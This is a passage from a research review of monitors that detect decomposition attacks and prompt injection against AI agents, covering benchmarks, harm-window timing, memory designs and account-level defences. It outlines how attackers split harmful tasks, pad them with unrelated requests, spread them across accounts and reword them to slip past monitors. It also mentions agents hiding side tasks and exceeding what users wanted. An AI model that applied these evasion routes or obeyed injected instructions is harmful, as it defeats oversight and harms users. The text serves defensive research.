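| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.935 | 0.968 | 90.0% | 96.7% |

All nine models that ran both monitors had a higher AUC when they read the whole conversation. The two monitors also judged different things, so the history may not explain all of the improvement. Pramod and colleagues therefore tried a third monitor, which read the whole conversation but rated only the agent's latest action. With Gemma 4 it reached an AUC of 0.953 and a recall of 95.3%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the history.

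The results also support the claim that a lightweight monitor is enough for this dataset. With the conversation history, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 2B had a higher AUC than GPT-5.6 Luna had without it. Guard models did worse even when they received the whole conversation. Llama Guard 4 caught 83.4% of the attacks, or 89.5% with a policy written for the benchmark, and Qwen3Guard caught 69.3%.

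The original prompts gave mixed results. The plainest one caught 94.4% of attacks with Gemma 4 and 96.0% with Qwen3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model, again with false positives capped at 10%. Both figures are close to the 93% in the original paper. The prompts with worked examples did badly. With them, Gemma 4 gave the top score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations, so no threshold could keep false positives within the limit. Yet according to Pramod and colleagues, worked examples or step-by-step reasoning had put small models ahead of reasoning models in the original study.

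Reasoning no longer helped much either. It multiplied Gemma 4's output by 49 to 80 and raised its AUC by at most 0.036. It multiplied Qwen3.6's output by 38 to 113 and lowered its AUC for all four prompts. The set-up differed from the original because the new monitors also received tool outputs and averaged five answers for each score. Even so, a provider that changes the model behind its monitor should expect to test the prompt again.

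Pramod and colleagues say they replicated only the direction of the effect, because they used the same harmful series on which Chen and colleagues first found it. If those sub-tasks reveal the harmful goal more than a real attacker's would, both studies have the same flaw. The agent's replies might also have given the monitor hints, since the model that wrote them knew the harmful goal. To test this, the researchers had a model without that knowledge rewrite the replies to 50 attacks. The monitor flagged 40 of the attacks, compared with 42 before, and 34 of the 40 first flags fell on the user's own messages, which were the same in both versions. So any hints probably made little difference.

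A more practical worry is the 10% limit on false positives, which Pramod and colleagues chose because most of their monitors could not work with a stricter one. They tested three main monitors, run with Gemma 4, against both decomposition attacks and prompt injections. At a 2% limit, five of the six pairs of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold. Few providers would halt one in ten harmless conversations, so they could use a monitor like this to select conversations for a closer check, but could hardly rely on it alone to halt them.

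### Other monitors that read the conversation

There is less evidence from outside DecomposedHarm, and some of it concerns a different problem. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), the closest match to the image tasks, studies users who build a hateful picture story one harmless-looking panel at a time. A monitor that judged all the requests so far before each new image had high recall and very few false positives, whether users supplied only text or also their own pictures. The study recommends also checking finished stories, to catch those already in circulation.

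*THRD* (2026) describes a defence that needs no training, in which one component reads the conversation in order and returns "safe" or "unsafe". It checks for role-play, increasingly sensitive topics, and earlier turns that form a chain towards something harmful. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) instead trains a monitor that reads the conversation, including its own earlier comments, and gives the assistant advice before each answer. The training reward depends on whether the user's goal was harmful, but the monitor is not given that label and has to infer the goal from the conversation.

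Much of this newer work is about multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user coaxes a model step by step into something it would refuse if asked directly. Pramod and colleagues point out that the later turns of these jailbreaks are recognisably harmful, while no turn in a decomposition attack has to be. A monitor can therefore do well on multi-turn jailbreaks by reacting to the last message, so good results on them may not carry over to decomposition attacks.

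In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) examined CoSafe, an existing collection of 1,800 conversations. Every harmful conversation in it had three user turns and every harmless one had a single turn, so a program that only counted turns could classify them all perfectly. They built their own collection of 1,200 conversations, all eight turns long, and matched the harmful ones with harmless conversations on the same topics. Three models that read the full transcript were almost perfect on a version of this collection that a language model had paraphrased, including a Qwen3Guard with only 0.6 billion parameters.

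Near-perfect scores on synthetic conversations did not predict which of the three models would do well on attacks written by people. On 750 of these attacks and 222 harmless chats, all with three user turns, Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.997, while a small Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.695. The attacks escalate gradually, which may be why Qwen3Guard detected them so much better than the sub-tasks in DecomposedHarm.

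### Unrelated requests between the sub-tasks

An attacker's conversation may also contain requests unrelated to the attack. Between the sign-in page and the mailing script, the user might ask for a lunch menu and a spreadsheet formula. If a set of sub-tasks suffices for a harmful goal, it still suffices with unrelated requests added, but those requests make it harder for a monitor to pick out the sub-tasks that belong together.

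If the monitor's instructions ask for the overall intention of the conversation, a large number of harmless requests will tend to lower the score. The instructions could instead ask whether any of the requests would be dangerous in combination. Harmless requests would then no longer lower the score, but in a long and varied conversation, some group of them may well look sinister and cause a false alarm. The number of possible groups grows very fast, from 1,023 for ten requests to more than a million for twenty.

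Experiments have found different effects from adding unrelated sub-tasks. In the workshop study, they drastically reduced the monitors' accuracy. In the ICLR paper, the prompted monitors remained robust when Chen and colleagues added large numbers of random tasks and used automated methods to search for stronger attacks. Pramod and colleagues inserted a benign request into each gap between harmful sub-tasks with probability one half. Recall fell by one to five percentage points with Gemma 4, and the AUC changed by at most 0.012.

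Two of the three results, those from the larger studies, are therefore reassuring. But both used the same harmful series, and the conversations in the replication were fairly short, averaging 30 messages before the insertions and 42 after. Monitors can fail in other ways on much longer records. *Paranoid Monitors* reports that once the context exceeded 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave higher suspicion scores to harmless runs than to malicious ones. That experiment tested agents that sabotage their own work, using artificially lengthened versions of a single bank-transfer task, so the exact figure may not apply to misuse by users. However, an agent that reads files and web pages can reach 30,000 tokens quickly.

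### What the monitor remembers

The cumulative monitor keeps the full text of every sub-task and reads it all again at each step. If each sub-task is L tokens long, then after n sub-tasks it has read

L × (1 + 2 + … + n) = L × n(n + 1) / 2 tokens.

The total number of tokens the monitor reads grows with the square of the conversation's length, so a conversation ten times as long requires roughly a hundred times as many. A provider could reduce this by keeping a running summary, or only a score, instead of every sub-task. The table below compares the three methods for sub-tasks of 50 tokens and a summary of 400 tokens. It leaves out the monitor's instructions and output.

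| Form of memory | Tokens read after 7 sub-tasks | After 50 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1,400 | 63,750 | 6,262,500 |
| Running summary and latest sub-task | 3,150 | 22,500 | 225,000 |
| Stored score and latest sub-task | 350 | 2,500 | 25,000 |

For a series of seven sub-tasks, the median in the agent part of DecomposedHarm, the full history uses very few tokens, and a summary would use more. The summary uses fewer only after the 17th sub-task. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) found the same pattern in practice. Its summary kept the input for each decision within a fixed size, but on short conversations it used 1,830 tokens on average, while the full history used 861. Pramod and colleagues add that actual token use grows less steeply than the formula suggests, since a monitor doesn't have to run after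 every message. The scam-detection system makes a decision only every three turns.

Another way to process fewer tokens is to shorten the history without interpreting it. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) trained guard models on conversations rewritten as a single message, for example as a list with hyphens. The best version cut the input from 3,231 tokens per conversation to 173 and still detected 93.8% of the attacks in a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks.

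Unlike a list of the original requests, a summary can lose important details, because whoever writes it has to decide what to keep before knowing what will matter. After step 3 of the phishing example, a sensible summary might be "the user is preparing a page for a new payroll system". This leaves out that the page saves what people enter, so the request to email everyone a link would look routine.

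General research on conversation memory doesn't settle whether a monitor should read the full conversation or a summary. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models had to track changing facts over 100 turns. Their accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns when they had the full history, but held up when they had a summary that had been checked for correctness. In *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), however, keeping the original text mostly beat rewriting it as notes. The checking may explain the difference. When a monitor summarises an attacker's conversation, nobody confirms that the summary includes the right things.

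Pramod and colleagues tested a monitor that judges exact quotations instead of the full conversation. One model picks out at least five suspicious passages word for word, and a second model judges them together with the user's opening request. At the 10% limit, this monitor caught 93.2% of the attacks with Gemma 4, including those with unrelated requests mixed in. A monitor that judged the same actions from the full text caught 94.3%. Using quotations shortens what the second model reads, but the first model still has to reread the conversation every time, so the method doesn't avoid the growth in computation.

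A stored score is the cheapest form of memory. *SafeDream* (2026) uses a statistical method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from the 1950s. It starts with a risk score rₜ between 0 and 1 for each turn and converts it to log-odds, Λₜ = ln(rₜ / (1 − rₜ)). It then subtracts κ, the average log-odds in harmless conversations, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero:

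Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ), with G₀ = 0

The system raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit A. Suppose that κ is −3, which corresponds to a risk of about 5%, and that A is 4. A sub-task that scores 10% has log-odds of about −2.2, so it adds 0.8 to the total. Five such sub-tasks in a row set off the alarm, even though a score of 10% is far too low to justify a flag on its own.

This works only if every sub-task looks at least slightly worse than average. If each turn is scored on its own and the sub-tasks score 5% like everything else, the total stays near zero however dangerous the combination is. The total can also shrink, since one unrelated request with a score of 1% would subtract 1.6 and cancel the contribution of two suspicious sub-tasks. To detect a decomposition attack, the monitor has to combine the content of the sub-tasks, which a running total doesn't preserve.

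Other systems are designed to make the stored number more informative. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) adds 0.2 when scores rise over three or more turns in a row and 0.7 when the user keeps sending nearly the same message; the blocking threshold is 0.7. These rules can catch a user who escalates or keeps retrying a failed attack. The phishing series would trigger the rising-score rule only if each request, judged alone, looked worse than the one before, and it would not trigger the repetition rule.

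Mishra and colleagues' system stores measures of how far the conversation has drifted from its opening purpose, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the model has become more willing to comply. A weighted average of the three reached an AUC of only about 0.60 on their paraphrased conversations. A small neural network trained on how such signals develop over a conversation did much better, reaching 0.919 on human-written attacks, though Qwen3Guard with the full transcript was better still.

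For conversations of ordinary length, a provider has little reason to give up the original text. The user's requests take up few tokens, and the provider can recheck them whenever a new request makes an old one look different. In very long agent sessions, more text may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills, Caspary and Stickland on agents that hide a side task across many code changes. Monitors that just received more history missed the side task, and only one that tracked how suspicious steps built up caught it.

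## Instructions, actions and the right moment for an alarm

Chen and colleagues' monitor reads what the user asks for but not what the model does in response. This matters more when the model is an agent that can send email or move money, because an agent may refuse a request, misread it, or do something the user never asked for. Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, built their benchmark to compare monitors that judge the instructions with monitors that judge the agent's actions. They also measured whether the alarm comes at a useful moment, which most earlier tests ignored.

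### Instructions the user never sent

Prompt injection, in which an agent obeys an instruction planted in a tool result, is the clearest reason to monitor more than the user's prompts. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise her email, and one message contains an instruction to forward recent invoices to an outside address. A monitor that reads only her prompts would miss that instruction, because it receives only her request for a summary.

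If the monitor also read the email, it could find the instruction, but that wouldn't show whether the agent will obey it. A well-trained agent ignores the instruction and writes the summary. If the monitor halts the conversation anyway, anyone who can email this worker can stop her agent.

### What a monitor sees, when it scores and what it judges

Pramod and colleagues define a monitor M by three choices. Its view V_M is the part of the conversation it receives. Its cadence C_M is the set of messages at which it gives a score. Its scoring function f_M turns the view at message t into a suspicion score σₜ. With a threshold θ, the first flag comes at

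t*(θ) = min { t ∈ C_M : σₜ ≥ θ }

The monitor flags the conversation at t*, the earliest scored message whose score reaches the threshold. If no score does, t* is infinite and the monitor never flags the conversation.

The main monitors in the benchmark differ as follows:

| Monitor | What it sees | When it scores | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message | The agent's latest message | At each agent message | The agent's action |
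| Whole conversation, content-framed | Everything so far | At every message | The intention behind all the tasks together |
| Whole conversation, action-framed | Everything so far | At each agent message | The agent's current action |
| Quotations | Suspicious passages and the opening request | At each agent message | How suspicious the agent's conduct is |
| Chen and colleagues' prompts | User messages and tool results | At each of those | The probability of a harmful goal |

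Monitors can classify the same text by what the conversation is about (content-framed) or by what the agent is doing (action-framed).

### The harm window

To decide whether an alarm is timely, Pramod and colleagues mark three points in each harmful conversation:

- E, the evidence onset, is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful.
- O, the goal onset, is the first message in which it commits to the attacker's overall goal.
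- O_exec, the execution onset, is the first tool call at or after O. If no tool call follows, it is O itself.

The harm window is W = [E, O_exec], the stretch from the first harmful commitment to the execution of the goal. A monitor earns credit for a harmful conversation only if its first flag falls inside this window. The objective is to choose the monitor and the threshold that

maximise P(t* ∈ W | harmful), subject to P(t* < ∞ | harmless) ≤ α

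The second part is the false-positive budget, with α again at 10%. A flag anywhere in a harmless conversation uses some of that budget. In harmful conversations, ordinary recall is the sum of the early, timely and late shares, but only the timely share counts towards the objective.

In one of the benchmark's phishing attacks, for example, the user wants financial data from a company called InnovateCorp. The attack has 72 messages, numbered from 0 to 71.

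| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Writes an email designed to obtain employees' passwords, and saves it | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email to staff (E) | Timely |
| 67 | Commits to mailing the stolen data to the attacker (O) | Timely |
| 68 | Makes the tool call that sends the data (O_exec) | Timely |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Late |

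The email drafted at message 14 is already a phishing email, but under the labelling rules a draft isn't harmful until the agent commits to sending it. A provider might reasonably disagree and want an alarm at message 14.

The window also accepts late flags. Between messages 25 and 67, the agent sends the emails, saves the passwords that come back and logs in to the company's portal as an employee. A first flag at message 67 earns as much credit as one at message 25, although the attacker has the passwords by then. This window is unusually long, at 44 messages. The median is 10 for decomposition attacks and 2 for injections, where the agent usually announces the injected task and carries it out immediately.

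### Six thousand simulated conversations

The benchmark contains 6,219 conversations:

| Set | Conversations | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition attacks | 582 | The agent carries out the sub-tasks |
| Harmless controls | 583 | The agent does ordinary jobs with several steps |
| Attacks with interleaved requests | 582 | Harmless requests separate some of the sub-tasks |
| Refusals | 1,644 | The agent goes along with an attack for a while, then declines |
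| Injections that succeed | 1,881 | The agent obeys an instruction in a tool result |
| Injections that fail | 947 | The agent ignores the instruction and does the user's task |

The requests in the first three sets come from DecomposedHarm. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's turns and invented the results of the agent's tool calls. To make the refusals, Pramod and colleagues cut off copies of 548 attacks at three different points (E, O and a random turn between them) and had Gemma write a refusal there. Each refused conversation is therefore identical to a successful attack up to the refusal.

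The researchers built the injection examples from recorded runs of AgentDojo, an earlier test in which agents do office, banking, travel and Slack tasks while tool results contain instructions meant to hijack them. They kept each run up to the tool result with the injected instruction. Gemma then wrote three continuations, in which the agent does both tasks, only the injected one, or only the user's. The harmful and harmless conversations therefore contain the same kind of injected instruction and differ in whether the agent follows it.

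This method makes close comparisons possible, but the conversations don't closely resemble real traffic. No tools actually ran, so Gemma generated the search results, the employees' replies and the confirmations that an email had gone out. Because Gemma had access to the attacker's goal, it sometimes showed the agent acting on that goal before the user had asked.

Pramod and colleagues had some replies rewritten without that knowledge. They also hid the user's stated intentions from a monitor, and then the agent's commentary as well. Recall on 50 attacks rose from 70% to 72% with the intentions hidden and to 84% with both hidden, so the monitor wasn't relying on careless remarks. The invented tool results could still contain other hints.

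The labels for E are a bigger concern for the timing results. Claude Opus 5 chose them without seeing where DecomposedHarm places the harm. It found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 attacks, and the researchers left those out of the timing scores. When GPT-5.6 Sol independently labelled 40 of the conversations, it picked the same message in 27. The two models disagreed mostly about whether an action was harmful. A monitor can therefore lose credit over a judgment that two capable models disagree on. The injection labels are more dependable because a fixed rule places E at the message where the agent starts to obey the injection.

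### Judging the content or the action

The researchers tested 17 configurations: 14 prompted monitors and 3 set-ups of guard models. The table gives results for four of the prompted monitors, all run with Gemma 4. AUC is again the chance that a harmful conversation scores higher than a harmless one. "In window" is the largest share of attacks whose first flag was timely while false positives stayed within 10%.

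| Monitor | Decomposition, AUC | Decomposition, in window | Injection, AUC | Injection, in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message | 0.904 | 33.4% | 0.921 | 62.4% |
| Whole conversation, content-framed | 0.960 | 16.6% | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
| Whole conversation, action-framed | 0.952 | 43.3% | 0.985 | 94.9% |
| Quotations | 0.953 | 49.5% | 0.990 | 90.0% |

Framing the monitor around content or actions hardly affects its AUC on decomposition attacks. On injections, the content-framed monitor is little better than chance, while the action-framed one is almost perfect. The content-framed monitor gave the top score to 63% of the conversations in which the agent had ignored the injection, so no threshold could keep its false positives within the budget.

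A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Pramod and colleagues used Chen and colleagues' plainest prompt, but also showed the monitor the agent's messages and asked about the agent's latest action instead of the purpose of the tasks. The AUC on injections rose from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma 4 and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6.

A content-framed monitor with an AUC of 0.52 may still be able to recognise an injection. The harmless conversations contain injected instructions too, so a monitor that detects every one of them will still fail to separate the two groups. But detecting the instruction doesn't explain all of the flags. For the few versions of Chen and colleagues' prompts that had a usable threshold, the researchers widened the window for a timely first flag to include the tool result with the injected instruction. Only 5% to 8% of the attacks then had a timely first flag,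 although these monitors flagged 17% to 25% of the attacks at some point. Most of their flags came before the injected instruction arrived.

Classifiers trained on a model's activations can make a similar mistake. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, distinguishes exposure, when an injected instruction is present, from commitment, when the agent makes the unsafe tool call. Sinha first trained a simple probe to separate unsafe runs of a small Qwen model from all other runs, many of which contained no injection. The probe perfectly distinguished runs with an ignored injection from clean runs, but among runs that all contained an injection, its AUC for predicting an unsafe action in advance was only 0.672.

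Training on exposed runs alone removed that shortcut. The same type of probe improved to 0.763, and a stronger one reached 0.853, with some warnings coming two steps before the action. A basic classifier using only the words in the visible text did equally well, at 0.855, so the useful evidence was available without access to the model's internal states. With two other small models, the probe did learn something about commitment from the mixed training data, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

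Guard models also had trouble with injections in the Oxford benchmark. Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of about 0.80, with either its own policy or one written for the benchmark, and Qwen3Guard had 0.63. Neither has a category for an agent that acts on an instruction its user never gave. A small general model isn't a safe substitute for injections, despite the finding that a lightweight monitor is good enough for decomposition attacks. When Pramod and colleagues replaced a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with the 2-billion-parameter version, the action-framed monitor's share of timely flags on injections fell from 94.2% to 25.6%.

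### Most alarms on decomposition attacks come early

Within the 10% budget, the monitors with a usable threshold caught 78% to 96% of the decomposition attacks, but even the best placed its first flag in the harm window in only about half of them. These timing figures are themselves optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold with the best timing on the same conversations they used for the test. They also tried fixing the threshold beforehand, using a separate tenth of the harmless conversations. With Gemma 4, the first flags then fell as follows:

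| Monitor | Early | In window | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| Whole conversation, content-framed | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Whole conversation, action-framed | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Quotations | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% |

Late alarms are rare. The content-framed monitor catches 93.7% of the attacks, but nearly all of its alarms come before the agent has committed to anything harmful. The action-framed monitor's false-positive rate here is 13%, slightly above the limit, so a stricter threshold would probably have improved its timing.

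Early alarms can have a reasonable basis. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or compiling a profile of a private person from public pages. Two were on actions that already counted as harmful, so the label was late. One had no reasonable basis. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the poor timing comes from a strict definition of harm. If flags up to 16 messages before E also count, the share of timely flags rises to 70–86% for the five monitors the researchers checked. However, conversations average 30 to 42 messages, so with an allowance that large, the share is a poor measure of timing.

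### Why credit for any early flag can flatter a monitor

DecomposedHarm's original scoring sets a deadline for the first flag but no earliest point, so a monitor can score well for reasons unrelated to the harm. For example, the phishing attack on InnovateCorp opens with a search for the company's employee portal. A monitor that flagged every mention of an employee portal would catch this attack immediately, but it would also flag new employees who can't find the sign-in page.

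Counting false positives should expose such a monitor, but only if the harmless test conversations include people looking for employee portals. The Oxford benchmark is a partial check because its harmless series often open with nearly the same request as the attacks they are paired with. But few test sets are likely to cover every innocent way a conversation can begin like an attack.

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, found a monitor that benefited from this kind of scoring. They studied programming agents that depart from their assigned task, for example by copying secrets to an outside server. A guardrail with 847 pattern-matching rules flagged 86% of these runs, so it would look good to someone who checked only recall. But only 23% of those flags came at the first violation or within three steps after it, about the same as random timing would produce (24%). More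 than three-quarters came earlier, while the agent was still writing harmless code.

In that study, an early flag is wrong because nothing is amiss until the agent departs from its task. But in a decomposition attack, the user intends harm from the first request, so an early halt stops the right person. *StepSafe* (2026) uses a scoring rule consistent with this view. An attack counts as successful unless the monitor intervenes at or before the harmful step, and the researchers deliberately don't score whether the intervention falls inside a window. They count false alarms on safe runs separately.

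Both rules are defensible, since a deadline measures whether the monitor could have prevented the harm, while a harm window also tests whether the agent had done anything wrong by the time the alarm came. This additional check matters more if the provider halts conversations automatically, because the provider will have to justify the halt with the evidence available at that moment. If a flag only leads to closer inspection, the provider may want an early one on suspicious preparation.

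### When the agent refuses

The refusals test whether a monitor can detect that the danger has passed. When the agent refused at E, before doing anything harmful, the action-framed monitors flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations with most of the models tested. All of these flags were on the earlier, preparatory messages, and the monitors almost never flagged the refusal itself.

The content-framed monitor flagged about 95% of the same conversations with Gemma 4 and gave the refusal an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10. It had to rate the intention behind the tasks, and when an agent declines because the requests look like fraud, its refusal is evidence of a bad intention.

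Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent was about to refuse anyway, so a flag prevents nothing and takes reviewers' time away from real attacks. This makes sense for a monitor meant to stop actions. But if the monitor selects accounts for review, flagging a user who has just tried to assemble a phishing attack is hardly a false alarm.

### Stopping an action before it happens

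Reading prompts has the clear advantage that the monitor can intervene before the agent acts. In the phishing attack, the user asks the agent to send the emails at message 24, and the agent commits to it at message 25. A flag at 24 would prevent the same emails, but it doesn't count as timely because the benchmark's window starts with the agent's message. When the researchers ignored scores on user and tool messages, so that the first flag had to fall on an agent message, the content-framed monitor's share of timely flags rose from 16.6% to 41.0%, compared with 43.3% for the action-framed monitor. Most of the difference between the two monitors on decomposition attacks therefore came from the content-framed monitor flagging one message too early.

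Action monitoring can raise an alarm nearly as early. A tool call is only text until the system executes it, so the system can hold the call while a monitor judges it. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) calls this pre-action review. In *ActGuard* (2026), the agent proposes an action and a list of tools it might plausibly use next. If the chosen tool isn't on the list, the system searches earlier tool results for text that could explain the choice. If the tool is on the list, the system checks where the call's details came from, since an attacker may change only a detail, such as the recipient's address. It then removes any injection it confirms and keeps the rest of the tool result.

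Holding a tool call doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon. That case needs a classifier that checks the response as the model writes it.

Actions may also be harder to disguise than words. Pramod and colleagues had a model reword conversations that a monitor had already flagged, without changing what the agent did. At the same threshold, the rewording got 7 of 80 attacks past the content-framed monitor and 2 of 80 past the action-framed one. This was a mild test, because a real attacker could also change the requests, and therefore the agent's actions.

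Anthropic checks both instructions and actions in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent work without asking its user to approve every command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, one check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an injection. A separate classifier judges each potentially risky action before it runs. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the tool results, where an attacker could plant text, or the agent's commentary, which might bias it toward approving the action. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so a monitor that judges actions also needs access to the prompts.

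The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic tuned it to catch overeager agents and honest mistakes, and it checks, among other things, whether the user authorised the action. This check offers little protection against a decomposition attack, because the user has asked for every step.

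Authorisation is even harder to judge when one agent hands work to others. An agent given a sub-task receives what looks like a request from its user. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when an agent delegates a sub-task, while the classifier can still compare it with the person's original request. Pramod and colleagues likewise suggest monitoring the agent that hands out the work, because its record contains every sub-request. But if an attacker runs that agent on a private computer, the provider receives only the separate requests.

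## Linking requests across conversations and accounts

A monitor that reads only the current conversation can't connect it to the user's earlier ones. Suppose the attacker who wants employees' passwords asks for the payroll notice one day, the sign-in page the next week and the mailing script the week after, each in a new conversation. The monitor then receives each sub-task without the others. If the attacker also uses several accounts, the provider's records list the requests under different names. If the attacker uses several providers, no single company has all the requests.

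*Magnet* reports a test on 336 scenarios in which a detector that judged each session separately was right 96.2% of the time when it raised a flag but found only 44.6% of the attacks.

### The Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses study

To test whether linking a user's requests helps, researchers need harmful tasks that an attacker would really have to split up. Brown and colleagues built such a collection in 2025 and called it Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They started from WMDP, an existing multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing, so an attacker has no reason to disguise them. GPT-4.1 rewrote the questions to be more dangerous, and the researchers kept a new question only if it passed three filters:

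1. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, which were willing to answer, all chose the same option. The researchers treated that option as correct.
2. A safety-trained Claude Sonnet model refused the question.
3. Two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got it wrong in at least four of five runs.

About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving the fifty biology questions that GPT-5 nearly always refused when asked directly. The paper gives the number of candidates as 4,800 in its main text and 7,500 in its appendix. The researchers also made fifteen cybersecurity questions in the same way.

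In the simulated attack, a weak model splits a multiple-choice question into sub-questions, sends them to a strong model with safeguards, and uses the answers to choose one of four options. Qwen2.5-7B alone did no better than guessing (about 25%). With GPT-5 answering the sub-questions, it reached 50.6%, a misuse uplift of roughly 25 percentage points.

The uplift depends heavily on which model the attacker already has. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open model, scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help, but 85% with help from Gemini 2.5. Open models have improved since then, so an attacker could probably now answer many of these questions without sending anything to a monitored service.

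Brown and colleagues then tested whether a monitor could distinguish sub-questions of the dangerous questions from those of ordinary WMDP questions. Classifying one request at a time, Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of only 0.60. Training it on examples of this attack raised the AUC to 0.76.

The researchers next judged users instead of requests, assuming the provider can trace all of a user's requests to one account. They tried two kinds of memory. A rolling window gives the classifier the user's latest 30 or so requests. This works when half the requests are harmful, but if the user also sends many harmless ones, the earlier sub-tasks drop out of the window. A buffer keeps the 30 requests with the highest individual suspicion scores, however old they are, and the classifier reads those together.

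The buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 on simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests when Llama 3 70B was the classifier. With the specially trained Llama Guard 3, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so a user's history seems to help most when the classifier can reason about it. The next table gives precision at the threshold that catches 90% of the harmful cases.

| Harmful share of the attacker's requests | Precision, one request at a time | Precision, buffer |
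|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |

The buffer works well even when harmless requests are mixed in, but more than four in five of its flags are wrong. In the researchers' design, the system denies a flagged user's later requests, which would be hard to justify with so many false flags. The buffer also misses sub-tasks that look ordinary, as a running total of scores does.

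### A stateful defence, step by step

A stateful defence for accounts can work as follows. When a new request arrives:

1. A cheap monitor scores the request alone. If the score is high enough, the system raises a flag at once.
2. The system stores a compact record with the account, the time, the score, the text or a short summary, and an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that similar texts have similar lists.
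3. The system retrieves earlier records that may belong with the new one, such as the account's most suspicious requests or those with similar embeddings.
4. If the retrieved scores add up to enough, a stronger model reads the records together and scores the group.
5. The group's score becomes the account's score, and the system flags the account if it reaches the threshold.

In the invented example below, one account sends five requests, each in a new conversation. The threshold is 0.8 for both single requests and groups. The system calls the stronger model when the four highest scores add up to at least 1.2.

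| Day | Request | Score alone | Sum of the four highest | Account's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A notice that the payroll system will change | 0.10 | 0.10 | None yet |
| 13 | A sign-in page in the company's colours | 0.35 | 0.45 | None yet |
| 25 | Code that saves what people enter on the page | 0.40 | 0.85 | None yet |
| 37 | A script that emails a notice to a list of people | 0.30 | 1.15 | None yet |
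| 49 | A script that copies a file to an outside address and deletes the original | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.95 |

No single request comes near 0.8. On day 49 the sum passes 1.2, the stronger model reads the requests together and scores them 0.95, and the system flags the account. A payroll office might make the same first four requests and then ask for a list of people who haven't signed in yet. If that request scored 0.05, the office's sum would be 1.15 and the stronger model would never read its requests. With a limit of 1.1, the stronger model would read both accounts' requests on day 37.

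The sum only determines whether the stronger model reviews the requests. Someone with four mildly suspicious requests about unrelated subjects could easily reach 1.2 too, so the stronger model has to check whether the requests fit together.

*Magnet* calculates an account's score differently, from what the model has supplied instead of what the user asked for. Experts first list the components of each type of attack. For phishing, these might be a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session j, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and fills in a row of ones and zeros, vⱼ, with a one for every component that the session produced. The account's inventory V combines the rows with a logical OR:

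V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ

The system keeps an inventory of the attack components each account has obtained. A component stays in the inventory once any session has supplied it, and harmless sessions don't change the inventory. For each type of attack, the account's score is the share of the required components in its inventory. The system flags the account when that score reaches a set threshold, and a reviewer can see which components led to the flag.

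This detector found 75.0% of the attacks, and its F1 of 84.0% implies a precision of about 95%. An alternative that kept the 20 most suspicious messages, much like the buffer, found 72.0% with a precision of 94.5%. The gap is small for a test of this size, so most of the improvement over the 44.6% for separate sessions seems to come from having a history at all. The inventory should be harder to swamp with repeated material. Adding 25 copies of one session to each history reduced the alternative's recall from 59% to 43% and the inventory's from 73% to 66%. But with 15 copies the alternative had higher recall, at 71% against 62%, so the evidence for this advantage is noisy.

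The inventory can also detect only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components, and it was tested on just two, phishing and a homemade incendiary device. Because components never expire, a web developer who has been a customer for years may accumulate a sign-in form, an email template and hosting instructions, and be wrongly flagged for phishing. The test set had roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless histories, so the inventory's precision on it is a poor guide to how often such false flags would occur in real traffic.

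### Searching across accounts

Within one account, the account number links the requests. Across accounts, the monitor needs some other link, and the most obvious one is similar content. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a monitor that uses it. Comparing each new request with every stored one would take too long, so the monitor sorts requests into clusters of similar ones and stores a centre for each cluster. It compares the new embedding e with every centre cⱼ and picks the closest:

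j* = arg maxⱼ ⟨e, cⱼ⟩

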